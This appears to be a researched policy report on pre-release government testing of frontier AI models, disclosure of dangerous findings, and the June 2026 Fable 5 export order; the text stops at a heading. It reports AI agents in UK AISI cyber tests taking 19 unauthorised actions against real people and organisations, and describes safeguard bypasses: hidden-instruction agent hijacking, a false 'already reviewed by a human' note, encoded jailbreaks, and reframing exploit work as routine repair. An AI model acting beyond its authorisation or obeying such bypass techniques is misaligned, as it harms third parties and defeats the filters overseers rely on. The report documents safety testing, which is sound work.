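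In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and directed it towards national security risks and foreign AI. The 2024 announcement included a promise to advance "safe and trustworthy AI innovation for all", while the May 2026 announcement emphasised national security and the state of international competition. The labs still give early access in exchange for feedback, but OpenAI and Anthropic had to renegotiate their memoranda to fit the new priorities. Nobody has published both the old and new texts, so outsiders can't tell whether the labs now provide more, less or different access.

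The May announcement added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the leading American developers under one testing programme. The administration seemed unsure what to do with it. Within days, CAISI staff were ordered to take down the web page about the new deals, with no explanation, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). An industry source also described a struggle over whether testing belonged in the Commerce Department or in the national security agencies. CAISI had just lost its director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. The White House pushed him out after four days, reportedly because of his connection to Anthropic, which it was fighting.

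### What the tests changed

The best-documented fixes date from 2025. In July, CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two previously unknown flaws. According to OpenAI, CAISI's team at first thought OpenAI's other defences made both flaws useless to an attacker. (CyberScoop, a security news site, attributed this mistake to OpenAI's engineers.) CAISI's team then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

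The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A shorter evaluation might have ended with a report of two harmless flaws, which is a good reason to give testers time and let security specialists work with AI researchers.

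UK AISI spent the same summer testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI retrained some of its filters, corrected how it enforced its rules, and closed gaps that let harmful material through without triggering moderation. According to OpenAI, UK AISI's view was that by the end it needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and that its attempts set off so many warnings that normal monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker.

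Testers could get past early versions of Anthropic's classifiers by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the content, a problem that Anthropic patched. They also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the classifiers didn't recognise them. Anthropic concluded that a patch would leave the classifiers open to similar attacks, so it redesigned the structure of its safeguards.

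These examples are specific enough to show that the testing improved the products, but the two companies chose them, in posts published on the same day. NIST referred readers to both posts as accounts of improvements that came from CAISI's work. That amounts to an endorsement, but not an independent record of CAISI's findings. Neither company mentioned a finding it disputed or a release it postponed. Labs and governments both want to close security holes, so cooperating on them is fairly easy. A test that showed a model was too dangerous to sell would strain a voluntary agreement much more.

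### The British institute

Britain began earlier but struggled at first to get access to models. At the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading labs and several governments backed testing before release. The following April, Politico reported that most of the major labs had still not given the British institute pre-release access. Anthropic's Jack Clark told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Two months later, Anthropic gave the institute the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart.

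A second dispute began after Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a safety report. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the commitments it made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Google said it was honouring them, but confirmed that UK AISI had received the model only after release.

The lawmakers had a better case on the late report than on the late access. Companies promised at Seoul to be open about their safety work and to explain how governments were involved in testing, "if at all", but they did not promise UK AISI access to every model before launch. Google had also described the March version as experimental, which makes it harder to say when the model was released. An agreement that promises access "before release" needs to define release, because labs now launch models in stages.

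Like CAISI, UK AISI depends on the labs' consent, but it publishes more about named models, including its 2026 results on Mythos and GPT-6 Astra. British legislators can therefore read some findings without being invited to a private briefing. The institute has also published its own failures, such as the cyber tests of July 2026 in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off important safeguards. Governments need that kind of access to learn what a model can do, but it also makes them responsible for containing the model.

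### The order of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up another route for evidence. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify.

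The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the labs. Under it, a lab can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to get it early. Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the lab gives the model to other trusted partners, so the general public could wait considerably longer. News reports usually describe the 30 days as a period before release.

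The order forbids reading these provisions as a mandatory licence. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in the lead, while the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, is only consulted. This shifts some of the work to the security agencies, which have more experience with cyberattacks but publish far less.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready before the framework existed. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. One source said officials stepped in because the model's abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos. Earlier that month, the Commerce Department had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which gave OpenAI a recent example of what could happen to a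 lab that fell out with the government.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). It sent customers' names to the government and received feedback on them (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). In a memo to employees, Sam Altman wrote that officials were approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026).

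OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, found bugs in Chromium and Firefox, along with some building blocks of an attack. It did not produce a complete working attack on its own under the conditions tested, so OpenAI placed it below its "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. OpenAI also spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks. It admitted that thresholds couldn't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

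CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told reporters that the administration had given the company a green light, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). General release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official rejected the phrase "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

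The official was right about the law, but OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse. Altman had spoken to Lutnick in the week of the preview, and a source said the secretary wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an "informal" licensing system with no consistent rules. That description seems fair, since officials review a company's customers and nobody has published the criteria. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, although Altman later called it "very productive" on CNBC (Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026)).

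The effect of the evidence is harder to determine. If the source is right, evidence of the model's cyber abilities prompted the request to limit it. No public document shows that CAISI's later tests ended the restriction. OpenAI had said from the start that it hoped for a broad release within weeks, Altman had suggested a couple of weeks, and it took almost exactly that long. The timetable would look the same whether CAISI had found nothing, had found a flaw that OpenAI quickly fixed, or had needed time to finish. A one-page public summary of what CAISI tested and what changed would have shown which of these happened without revealing how to attack anything.

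### A framework that only some companies have seen

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the final version with invited companies on 4 August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. The threshold for covered models is classified, but the framework is not, so the administration could release it.

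Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a framework that covers only closed models, whose developers don't release the underlying files. A covered model must be state of the art and pose national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. Several parts of the government will take part in each review. Meanwhile, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees' access is limited. Nolan takes these to be the lab's own employees. If that is right, the limit would address the risk that a lab uses a dangerous model internally while the government is still testing it.

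Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testers will then see something close to the final product, including its safeguards. But by that stage the lab has paid for the training and probably planned the launch, so major changes will be expensive and the lab will have more reason to dispute the test results.

Smaller labs objected to the secrecy and to the design. Some told Nolan they worried customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved", and companies working with open models didn't know whether they could submit them. Other people thought the exclusion might help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer hurdles. Both effects are possible, since a federal review may well reassure a hospital buying software, and a start-up with little money will be glad to avoid a month's delay.

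The complaint about secrecy is stronger. A company needs to know the rules to prepare for a review or decide sensibly whether to volunteer for one, and three of its largest competitors helped to shape those rules. The administration has a legitimate reason to keep the test questions secret, because a lab could train a model to do well or badly on them. That doesn't justify hiding who may apply, how long a review takes or how a company can challenge a mistake.

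Leaving out open models also creates a security gap. Once a developer has published a model's files, CAISI can download and test them without an agreement, as it has done with Chinese models, but by then nobody can recall the copies. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for a capable open model than for a closed one, whose developer can still change the safeguards or withdraw access.

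Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises the arrangement for giving the NSA's director both a leading role in setting the standard for covered models and the power to decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models, while security agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Adding an assessor would use up scarce time in a 30-day review, but publishing criteria would take little time.

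### Whether CAISI can check what it receives

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, roughly two a month since the first agreements. Some were of unreleased models. The total doesn't measure how thorough the evaluations were, because two months spent attacking one product and two days running a standard set of questions would each count as one. CAISI hasn't published most of the evaluations.

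CAISI's budget suggests that it can't often test models in depth. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts CAISI's operating funds for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, which CAISI had to spread over two years. IFP estimates the full cost of a technical employee at around $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing. The Next Web's figure of nearly 200 staff is therefore hard to believe, unless other agencies pay most of them.

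IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything that the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it. The estimate breaks down as follows:

| Work | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |
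| Computing, contractors, support staff and other costs | About $32 million |

Much of IFP's $84 million estimate would pay for standards, diplomacy and other work, so it is misleading to treat the whole gap between it and CAISI's present $15 million budget as a shortage of testers, as people often do. IFP also wrote the estimate to argue for more funding. Even so, monitoring and running evaluations would take nearly all of CAISI's present budget, leaving little for designing new tests. IFP's cheaper version, at $26 million, would cover basic evaluations of the main risks. The president's 2027 budget request asks for $27 million, but officials prepared it before Anthropic and OpenAI released the models that caused so much alarm in the spring.

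If OpenAI had rented the chips for its GPT-5.6 jailbreak search at $1 an hour, a low rate, the search would have cost $700,000. That is almost 5% of CAISI's annual budget for one kind of test on one family of models. A few skilled people can find what an automated search misses, as they did with ChatGPT Agent, so CAISI doesn't need to match this spending. But it does need enough staff to notice when a lab's test was too easy or when a model failed only because the evaluator set it up badly. IFP points out that this can mean reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning.

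OpenAI asked for a stronger CAISI in its June 2026 proposal for federal rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A bipartisan draft bill released the same week would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 (Tech Jacks Solutions), but Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

With its current resources, CAISI can probably confirm or refute a narrow claim, such as whether a model can exploit a particular kind of software flaw, and it can find serious weaknesses in safeguards when it has enough time. It can't reliably confirm that a model is safe across every area that worries officials. More money would help with that, but CAISI would still lack some of the evidence, because the published terms don't require labs to provide their misuse logs, a list of the dangerous-capability tests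 they have run, or proof that the model they release is the one CAISI tested.

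## How do labs share findings too dangerous to publish?

Labs keep some evidence private because it would help attackers. For example, the most convincing proof that a model has found a flaw in a web browser is a program that uses the flaw to break in. Publishing that program would let anyone check the finding, but it would also give criminals a working attack. When a lab withholds it, officials have to rely on the word of the company and the few people it has given access.

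Some findings are easier to check than others. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green compared attacks on a code that run in a few hours with results that speed up an attack without making it practical. For the first kind, the finder can send out the software and let anyone confirm that it works. The second kind is harder to confirm. A computer can check a formal proof, but human experts often still have to check that the proof is about the right claim.

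A lab could demonstrate a working cryptographic attack without revealing the method by letting an outsider choose a test key and then breaking it. It can't do this for an attack that nobody can yet run to the end, because the outsider would have to check the reasoning, which the lab wants to protect.

### Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure is the standard way to handle dangerous findings in computer security. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the software, which confirms the problem and sends its customers an update. The finder then publishes the details. Other specialists can check the work at that point, and attackers gain much less from reading it.

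People who report software flaws usually set a deadline for fixing them, because a company that can keep a flaw secret indefinitely has little reason to hurry. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. In 2025 it also began announcing, about a week after each report, which product had a problem and when the deadline would expire, without technical details.

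### Mythos in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published its system card, but did not release the model to the public. The company reported that the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model to give the software industry time to prepare. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the developer Willison (2026) found this reason persuasive.

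Anthropic offered the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic (2026) named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and about 50 organisations had access at the start. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) reports that Anthropic backed the programme with $100 million in credits for using the model, and calls it a departure from how companies had released proprietary frontier models. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019, but it only suspected harm and had no list of flaws like Anthropic's.

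For each flaw on that list, the programme worked much like coordinated disclosure, since someone maintained the software and could repair it. But no update can remove the general skill at finding flaws from the next company's model, so Anthropic could offer defenders a head start but couldn't know how long it would last. OpenAI was already releasing its own cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in stages that month.

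Governments wanted someone other than Anthropic to judge whether Mythos was a real advance. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that UK AISI was well placed to do this because it had early access to the model and had run the same cyber tests on earlier models since 2023. No model could complete any of the institute's expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but Mythos solved most of them.

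Comparing Mythos with models already on sale is more useful for judging whether Anthropic was right to limit access. UK AISI reported that in a simulated takeover of a company network, Mythos completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model. Mythos was also the first model to finish in any of its attempts, which matters more than the gap in averages because an attacker who stops at step 16 has not taken over the network. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version also became the first model to complete the institute's other simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

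These results support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable. They can't confirm the number of flaws it found in real products, because the institute used puzzles and simulated networks. Evidence about real products came later from the partners, who by 2 June had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That total is good evidence that defenders found the model useful, but it doesn't show how many of the flaws attackers could have exploited. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations to the project, after several weeks of work with the US government, open-source maintainers and its existing partners.

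### The briefings in Washington

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each gave House Homeland Security Committee staff a classified briefing on the same day in April. The briefings covered the companies' new cyber models, what the models could mean for critical infrastructure such as power and water systems, and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on a large scale. OpenAI had also briefed other House and Senate committees and the White House that week. Anthropic described its briefing as part of its regular contact with congressional staff. Both companies were arranging access to the models for federal agencies.

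A classified briefing lets a lab describe an attack that it couldn't describe in a public hearing. But staff who want a second opinion can ask only people with the right clearance, and few academic specialists have it. Staff can partly check a lab's claims by putting the same questions to two competitors in separate sessions and comparing the answers. This works less well when the competitors have the same interest, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in persuading Congress to act against Chinese copying.

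Members of the committee were more outspoken about another briefing that week, on jailbroken models. They saw how someone could use these models to carry out a school shooting or a bombing, which Representative August Pfluger called "very scary". His colleague Andy Ogles was struck that most of it was "readily off the shelf". A congressional office could therefore ask its own expert to repeat the demonstration, which it could not do with a classified result on an unreleased model. But a frightening answer doesn't show how much more the model would help an attacker than a search engine would.

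US policy changed quickly over the next eight weeks. CAISI extended its testing agreements to three more developers in May, and President Trump signed his executive order on frontier models on 2 June. Later in June, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

Mythos very probably influenced the June order. The order is mostly about cyber abilities, which Anthropic had warned about, and its "trusted partners", who get a model before everyone else, resemble the members of Project Glasswing. The administration was in open conflict with Anthropic and had little reason to take its word, but UK AISI's published results gave officials a separate reason to take the danger seriously. OpenAI's similar model and the private briefings may have mattered as much.

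### The cryptographic weaknesses

Anthropic was able to publish some discoveries in full. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described new attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep online data private. Neither attack affected any system in use, so other cryptographers could examine the work without putting anyone's data at risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic also found weaknesses in cryptography that does protect the internet, and they reported these privately to the US government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they had been discussing the weaknesses with the NSA and CAISI since the summer, and that Google took part to a lesser extent. The labs had not broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

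The public learned of this on 2 December, when the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They said the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Officials did not name the affected systems. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the advice the same day (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

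The next day The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The companies' joint statement of 5 December did not mention a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and that the companies had reported them promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

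Within two days, Reuters cited two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused this research at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One source said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google had nearly stopped its own in November. VandeHei also reported the request but wrote that it was unclear whether every lab had complied.

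These accounts can all be true, because the joint statement neither confirmed nor denied a pause. The evidence for the request is fairly strong, because three news organisations reported it and Sam Altman said on a podcast broadcast on 6 December that "the government correctly has decided they get to make" decisions about such research. The evidence about what each lab stopped doing is weaker, because it comes from unnamed sources and Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters.

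If Reuters is right, the joint statement left out the government's most important request, which was to pause the research. The companies described their testing in the present tense and explained why it was valuable, so anyone who read only the statement would probably have thought the research was continuing. The companies may not have felt free to mention a pause after agreeing to consult the government about disclosure.

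### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

The companies supported their position by citing Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner. In her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports caution about disclosing discoveries, because people need time to assess a weakness and protect their systems. But she opposes slowing down discovery itself, because people come to trust cryptography when it survives attacks, and because mathematical discoveries won't stay within one country or a few labs. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

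Goldwasser's distinction assumes that labs can keep an undisclosed discovery secret. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials worried China might steal the work, and a method can't be stolen before someone develops it. A pause is more reasonable if the labs' security is weak, and the NSA is better placed than Goldwasser to know how weak it is.

The pause also set Anthropic back nearly two months, according to one of Reuters' sources, who noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. That general lead may not hold for cryptography, but if it does, the pause had already used up most of it. Replacing the old encryption takes far longer. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and the federal deadline is 2030. So a pause can lower the risk of theft for a few months, but it can't keep the internet safe until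 everyone has switched, and while it lasts, defenders learn less about which systems to replace first.

The NSA was considering further measures, according to Reuters' sources, including security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, limits on what commercial customers could do, and a first look for the agency at any significant code-breaking result. It was unclear whether these would be formal requirements. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead.

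### How far the software model fits

| | Ordinary software flaw | Mythos | Cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the details or the model first | The software's maker | Selected partners and UK AISI | The US government |
| Who can fix the problem | The maker, with an update | Makers can fix each flaw; no one can remove the skill from rival models | Everyone who uses the affected methods, over several years |
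| What ends the secrecy | A fix or a deadline, often 90 days | Fixes for the flaws, wider access to the model | No date announced |
| Who can check in the meantime | The maker | UK AISI with its own tests, partners on their own code | Government experts and perhaps a few others who were briefed |

Coordinated disclosure fits the cryptographic case least well. No single company owns the mathematics, so the labs could not report the problem to one party and wait for an update. The repair also takes years, so publishing after a 90-day deadline would expose everyone who had not yet switched to a replacement.

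The NSA, which received the warning, also has mixed interests. A software maker is embarrassed by a flaw in its product but has no use for it. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks other people's codes, so it might want to keep a weakness secret in order to use it. In this case it seems to have acted as a defender. VandeHei reported that it issued its public warning sooner than even the companies had expected. But the agency chose to do that, and a finder who reports to a government without setting a deadline can't make it do the same next time.

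### What secrecy costs

Outsiders who can't examine a finding sometimes guess wrong about what it is. Two days before the government's announcement, Anthropic had published separate research that lowered its long-run confidence in two of the new post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's warning to that research. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote on 5 December that the secret weaknesses were unrelated to the research and did not affect the new standards. For three days, someone following the news could have believed that the weaknesses were in the new standards rather than the older methods, and might sensibly have delayed the switch that the NSA wanted to speed up.

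Specialists who could have corrected such mistakes mostly stayed quiet. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, wrote that the people who knew the details were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy and risked losing access if they spoke. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published one short statement that named no algorithms. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. According to Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply even though experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

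Secrecy also leaves some governments and companies knowing more than others. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects and delivers a large share of the world's websites, as saying that his company had been briefed but couldn't share all the details. British officials confirmed that an undisclosed finding existed, which suggests that close allies knew at least something. Most other governments and companies had only the public advice. One of Reuters' sources warned that some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

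The Mythos programme created a similar gap. All 11 partners that Anthropic named at the start were American, and several of them, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, had invested in the company. Anthropic had good reason to begin with the makers of the most widely used software, since fixing one operating system protects its users in every country. But a hospital or a foreign bank couldn't use the model to check its own software. Anthropic has since replaced the invitations with three levels of access that security teams can apply for.

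The people who give the briefings gain influence because they choose which findings to present and which uncertainties to mention, and few people in the room can correct them. The government also gains influence. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, and that in some ways this works like a secret system of regulation. A lab whose model is rejected or pulled back can't easily appeal to Congress or the press, because the evidence it would need is secret.

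Some checks on secret findings would pose little security risk. Labs could agree with the government on a date for reviewing what can be published, and let two or three cryptographers from outside both institutions examine the findings and report publicly on how serious they are. A lab can also publish a digital fingerprint of its secret report, a short code that is computed from the text but reveals nothing about its contents. When the report comes out, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the lab hasn't changed what it told the government.

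## What happened when the US government rejected Anthropic's technical case?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department acted against two Anthropic models because of a research report that the public couldn't read. Anthropic's technical arguments failed to persuade officials, but both models were back in service within three weeks. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over whether the armed forces could use Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It had made technical arguments there too, and that case was still in court in late November.

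### From release to withdrawal in four days

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had filters meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and nobody had objected.

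Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, so what happened next probably had more than one cause.

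Amazon researchers found that Fable 5 would identify security flaws in code if they presented the task as routine repair work. In one case, it also demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and Jassy did so the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan, he also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of every lab's frontier models.

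Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so Jassy had a financial reason not to raise concerns about it. His warning is therefore a credible sign that he was worried, but it doesn't show how serious the problem was. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Axios didn't name them or report what they had found. If they were repeating Amazon's concern, their calls added to the alarm without providing new evidence.

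The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A company source said the government called at 1 pm, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without further details. White House adviser David Sacks wrote the next day that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

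In each account, Anthropic argued and kept the model online. It could hardly have produced a real fix in 90 minutes, since it later needed about two weeks of work with the government to do so. Withdrawing the model was therefore the only quick way to comply.

The order arrived at 5:21 pm. It barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it had cut off all users by about 10 pm. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to say that the order effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

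The Commerce Department did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests it was probably a private letter telling a company that it needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip equipment about particular buyers in China, but had never used one this broadly. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic complied and sent engineers to Washington.

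### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, argued that the bypass was narrow because it unlocked one kind of behaviour, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It said that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had earlier spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards. It also argued that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass.

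The testing record was the least useful of these arguments. Anthropic had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks were likely, so Amazon's discovery didn't contradict its results. But an official can't judge how dangerous a new jailbreak is from the hours testers spent without finding a different kind.

The comparison with other models was stronger, because anyone with the report and access to the models could repeat it. By the end of June, Anthropic had published more detail. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model that Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an attack.

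Katie Moussouris, the only outside expert known to have read Amazon's report at the time, agreed with Anthropic, which had shared the report with her privately. She runs a security company, helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the requests were ones defenders need to make every day. She argued that nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software, and that foreign models beyond the reach of US export controls would soon match it.

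Moussouris said Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). Her review is valuable because she is an expert and was willing to criticise a department she advises, although Anthropic chose her as the reviewer. Other security professionals signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, but according to Moussouris they hadn't yet read the report. Their letter shows what experts thought of the policy but provides little evidence about Amazon's findings.

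Her description also shows a limit in Anthropic's comparison. Amazon had used open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. If those flaws were easy to find, a weak model and a strong one would both find them. A better test would have used the same bypass on flaws that only a model as capable as Mythos could find. Anthropic wrote that the bypass did not expose that level of ability, but its post doesn't describe such a test.

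Some people who accepted Anthropic's technical case still thought the company had handled the day badly. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the commentator thezvi concluded that there had been no jailbreak, but that Anthropic should have taken the model down when the government asked. A short voluntary pause would have harmed the company less than the order did. But it would also have set an awkward precedent, because Anthropic believed that every lab's safeguards had narrow weaknesses and that a recall for each one would stop new releases.

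### What the government knew

A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. The government has not published those tests. Anthropic wrote on the day of the order that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had to respond without seeing the test results, as officials have had to do in other cases.

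Officials gave reasons in public and to reporters. Sacks argued that a way around Fable 5's filters was serious almost by definition, because the filters separated a consumer product from the full cyber abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic itself had described as dangerous. An administration official told Axios that other labs' models were not national security threats because they did not reach Mythos's level.

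This explains why the comparison with weaker models failed to persuade officials. Anthropic was judging the output that had got past the filter, while officials were worried about the capabilities the filter was meant to block. Their concern was reasonable only if the same bypass could also have unlocked much harder work. The government could have shown whether it could by describing the hardest task its testers completed with the bypass.

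The White House may also have acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Tom's Hardware reports that Semafor attributed this claim to a person familiar with the matter. Anthropic said that the White House hadn't raised this suspicion during their conversations about the jailbreak. If Semafor's source is right, Anthropic's engineers spent that Friday rebutting only part of the government's case.

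The company's manner also counted against it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and been "overly confident", and that it could have avoided the order by pausing access or starting work on a fix. This suggests that officials wanted Anthropic to respond to the risk before they would listen to an argument that the risk was small, though the complaint doesn't affect the test results.

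### How the controls ended

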